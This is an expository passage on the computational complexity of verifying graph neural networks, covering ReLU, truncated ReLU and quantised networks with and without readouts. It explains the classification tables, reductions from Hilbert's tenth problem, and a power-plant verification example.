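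Formulas also translate back into truncated ReLU networks. If x and y are the truth values of two formulas, and r and b count the red and blue neighbours, the neurons are:

| Formula | Neuron |
|---|---|
| not the first formula | clamp(1 − x) |
| both formulas | clamp(x + y − 1) |
| more red than blue neighbours | clamp(r − b) |

The formulas and the networks can therefore express exactly the same properties. A network with a readout corresponds to formulas that can also count nodes in the whole graph.

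This correspondence and direct constructions for ReLU give the following classification for directed graphs. The column for a readout with only out-neighbours includes a case that Benedikt and colleagues left open and that is settled in the next subsection.

| Activation | No readout, out-neighbours only | No readout, both directions | Readout, out-neighbours only | Readout, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
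| Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Eventually constant | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

In an undirected graph, every neighbour can read every other, so only the readout matters:

| Activation | No readout | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
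| Eventually constant | decidable | undecidable |
| ReLU | undecidable | undecidable |

For truncated ReLU without a readout, the algorithm again unfolds the graph into a tree. A node can now have any number of children, but the children's values must satisfy a small system of linear equations and inequalities. If such a system has a whole-number solution, it has one with few non-zero entries. A node therefore needs only polynomially many kinds of children, although it may need exponentially many copies of each.

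The algorithm guesses the kinds and the numbers of copies, then checks one kind at a time. It needs to store only the path from the root to the current node, which fits in polynomial memory. If the number of layers is fixed, the check takes polynomial time after the guessing, and the problem is NP-complete.

### Products of counts

With a readout and edges in both directions, satisfiability becomes undecidable because a graph can represent multiplication. Benedikt and colleagues reduce from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether polynomial equations have a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this. The reduction only has to handle equations of the forms x = 1, x = y + z and x = y · z.

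The number of nodes of a given colour represents each variable. For x = y · z, the network requires that:

- every y-node has as many edges to x-nodes as there are z-nodes in the whole graph
- every x-node has exactly one edge from a y-node

With two y-nodes and three z-nodes, each y-node has three outgoing edges, making six in all. Each x-node receives exactly one of these edges, so there are six x-nodes. The readout is needed to count the z-nodes and to check that every node satisfies the rules.

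The network outputs 1 if all the rules hold and 0 otherwise. An error margin therefore doesn't make verification decidable here, although it does for sigmoid networks.

If nodes read only their out-neighbours, a network can't check the second rule. Benedikt and colleagues left open whether satisfiability is decidable in this case for networks with a readout and an eventually constant activation. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues partly answered this in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025), proving that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for such networks with truncated ReLU and integer weights.

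A short argument that neither paper gives settles the rest. A node's history is the list of its vectors in all rounds, and there are finitely many possible histories. For each history, we choose how many nodes have it and how many edges each of them sends to the nodes with each history. These numbers determine all sums in the network, because nodes read only their out-neighbours and the readout. We can also choose each node's outgoing edges independently of the other nodes' edges.

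The numbers must satisfy linear conditions, and an algorithm can decide whether whole numbers satisfying them exist. For truncated ReLU there are exponentially many histories, so the problem is in NEXPTIME for rational weights as well. It is also NEXPTIME-hard, since integer weights are a special case.

This argument fails when nodes can also read their in-neighbours. The number of edges leaving a group of nodes, which is the group's size times the number of edges per node, must then equal the number entering another group. The conditions therefore contain products of unknowns.

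### What an untruncated value can carry

An ordinary ReLU can pass on a count of any size. Benedikt and colleagues illustrate this with a node that has two out-neighbours. One points to many green nodes and the other to many blue nodes, and the question is whether there are as many green nodes as blue ones.

A ReLU network can easily decide this in two rounds. In the first round, the two out-neighbours count their green and blue nodes, and in the second, the first node compares the counts. A truncated network can count only up to some limit, so every such network fails to distinguish some pair of large counts. With a weight of 1/100, for example, clamp(r/100) distinguishes all counts up to 100 but equals 1 for both 100 and 101.

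Passing on counts also makes multiplication possible without a readout. Suppose a node points to three children, of which two are red, and nothing else points to the children:

| Round | What happens | ReLU | Truncated ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the parent counts its red children | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | each child copies the parent's value | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | the parent adds up its children's values | 6 | 1 |

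The ReLU network has computed 3 · 2. To prevent false results, it also counts each child's in-neighbours and rejects the graph if any child has more than one. Benedikt and colleagues combine these steps into a network that accepts some node exactly when a given system of equations has a solution. This network has 16 layers regardless of the number of equations, so limiting the depth does not make the problem decidable.

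A similar construction works on undirected graphs. Verifying ReLU node classifiers is therefore undecidable without a limit on the number of neighbours, even without a hub. Sälzer and Lange's decidable case depends on this limit, which prevents a graph from representing large numbers by the number of children.

Verification is decidable again if nodes read only their out-neighbours and there is no readout. The second round of the multiplication is then impossible because children can't read their parent. Any collection of graphs can be attached below a new node without changing the values inside them, so the possible sums over the new node's out-neighbours are the sums of any number of possible values. Benedikt and colleagues describe these sums with linear inequalities and an operation that adds up arbitrarily many solutions. Deciding whether such a description has a solution is NEXPTIME-complete,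 or NP-complete if the number of layers is fixed.

Adding a readout makes multiplication possible again. In the first round, every node receives the number of red nodes. In the second, the readout sums this number over all nodes, which gives the number of red nodes times the total number of nodes.

Benedikt and colleagues also ask whether a network accepts every node of some graph. They get mostly the same answers as for a single node, but leave open whether the problem is decidable for ReLU networks that have no readout and read only out-neighbours.

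### Quantised graph networks

In fixed-width arithmetic, every node again has finitely many possible values. Chernobrovkin and colleagues study quantised networks in which each node's update uses the values of its out-neighbours and a readout. Their arithmetic clips results that are too large, so with signed 8-bit integers, for example, a node with 127 neighbours of value 1 gets the same sum as a node with 1,000 of them.

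A quantised network clips the sums themselves, whereas a truncated ReLU network computes the exact sum before truncating it. The construction for x = y · z relies on these exact sums to compare unlimited counts. Since quantised sums have finitely many values, the activation function can be any function from machine numbers to machine numbers, so the sigmoid causes no special difficulty.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues consider three kinds of questions, with a network that classifies power plants as an example:

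- **Sufficiency:** does the network classify every plant that serves more than a thousand users as essential?
- **Necessity:** does every plant that it classifies as essential have at least three substations?
- **Consistency:** can it classify a wind farm with a total capacity below 12 megawatts as essential?

Of the three verification questions, the first two ask about all graphs and the third asks whether a suitable graph exists. A single logic can express both the network and the property, so one method can handle all three questions. Verification is coNEXPTIME-complete for the first two and NEXPTIME-complete for the third. These results assume that the number of bits is written in unary in the input, so the hardness doesn't come from exponentially long numbers.

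Without a readout, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, a result Chernobrovkin and colleagues attribute to a 2025 proof by Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard. A verifier can check one branch of the unfolded tree at a time, as it can for truncated ReLU, because no condition links distant nodes.

A readout can impose conditions on the whole graph, such as requiring exactly one node to have a certain label. The branches are then no longer independent, and the verifier has to track how many nodes of each kind the graph contains, where there can be exponentially many kinds. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove the upper bound by turning the question into an exponentially long set of counting constraints, which an algorithm can solve by guessing. They prove the lower bound by reduction from a tiling problem.

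A readout adds little to the computation needed to run a network. A network without one can simulate it if the input includes an extra set of edges joining every pair of nodes. But a verifier must consider only those graphs in which the extra set is complete, and a network without a readout can't check that it is.

This hardness depends on the unlimited size of the graphs. If the number of nodes has a fixed limit, finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype that searches for one within such a limit. If the search finds nothing, larger counterexamples may still exist.

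They also tested how much accuracy graph networks lose when their weights have only 8 bits. Accuracy generally changed by no more than one percentage point. However, the software stores activations as floating-point numbers between operations, so these networks don't quite match the ones in the theorem, where every number has the same fixed width.
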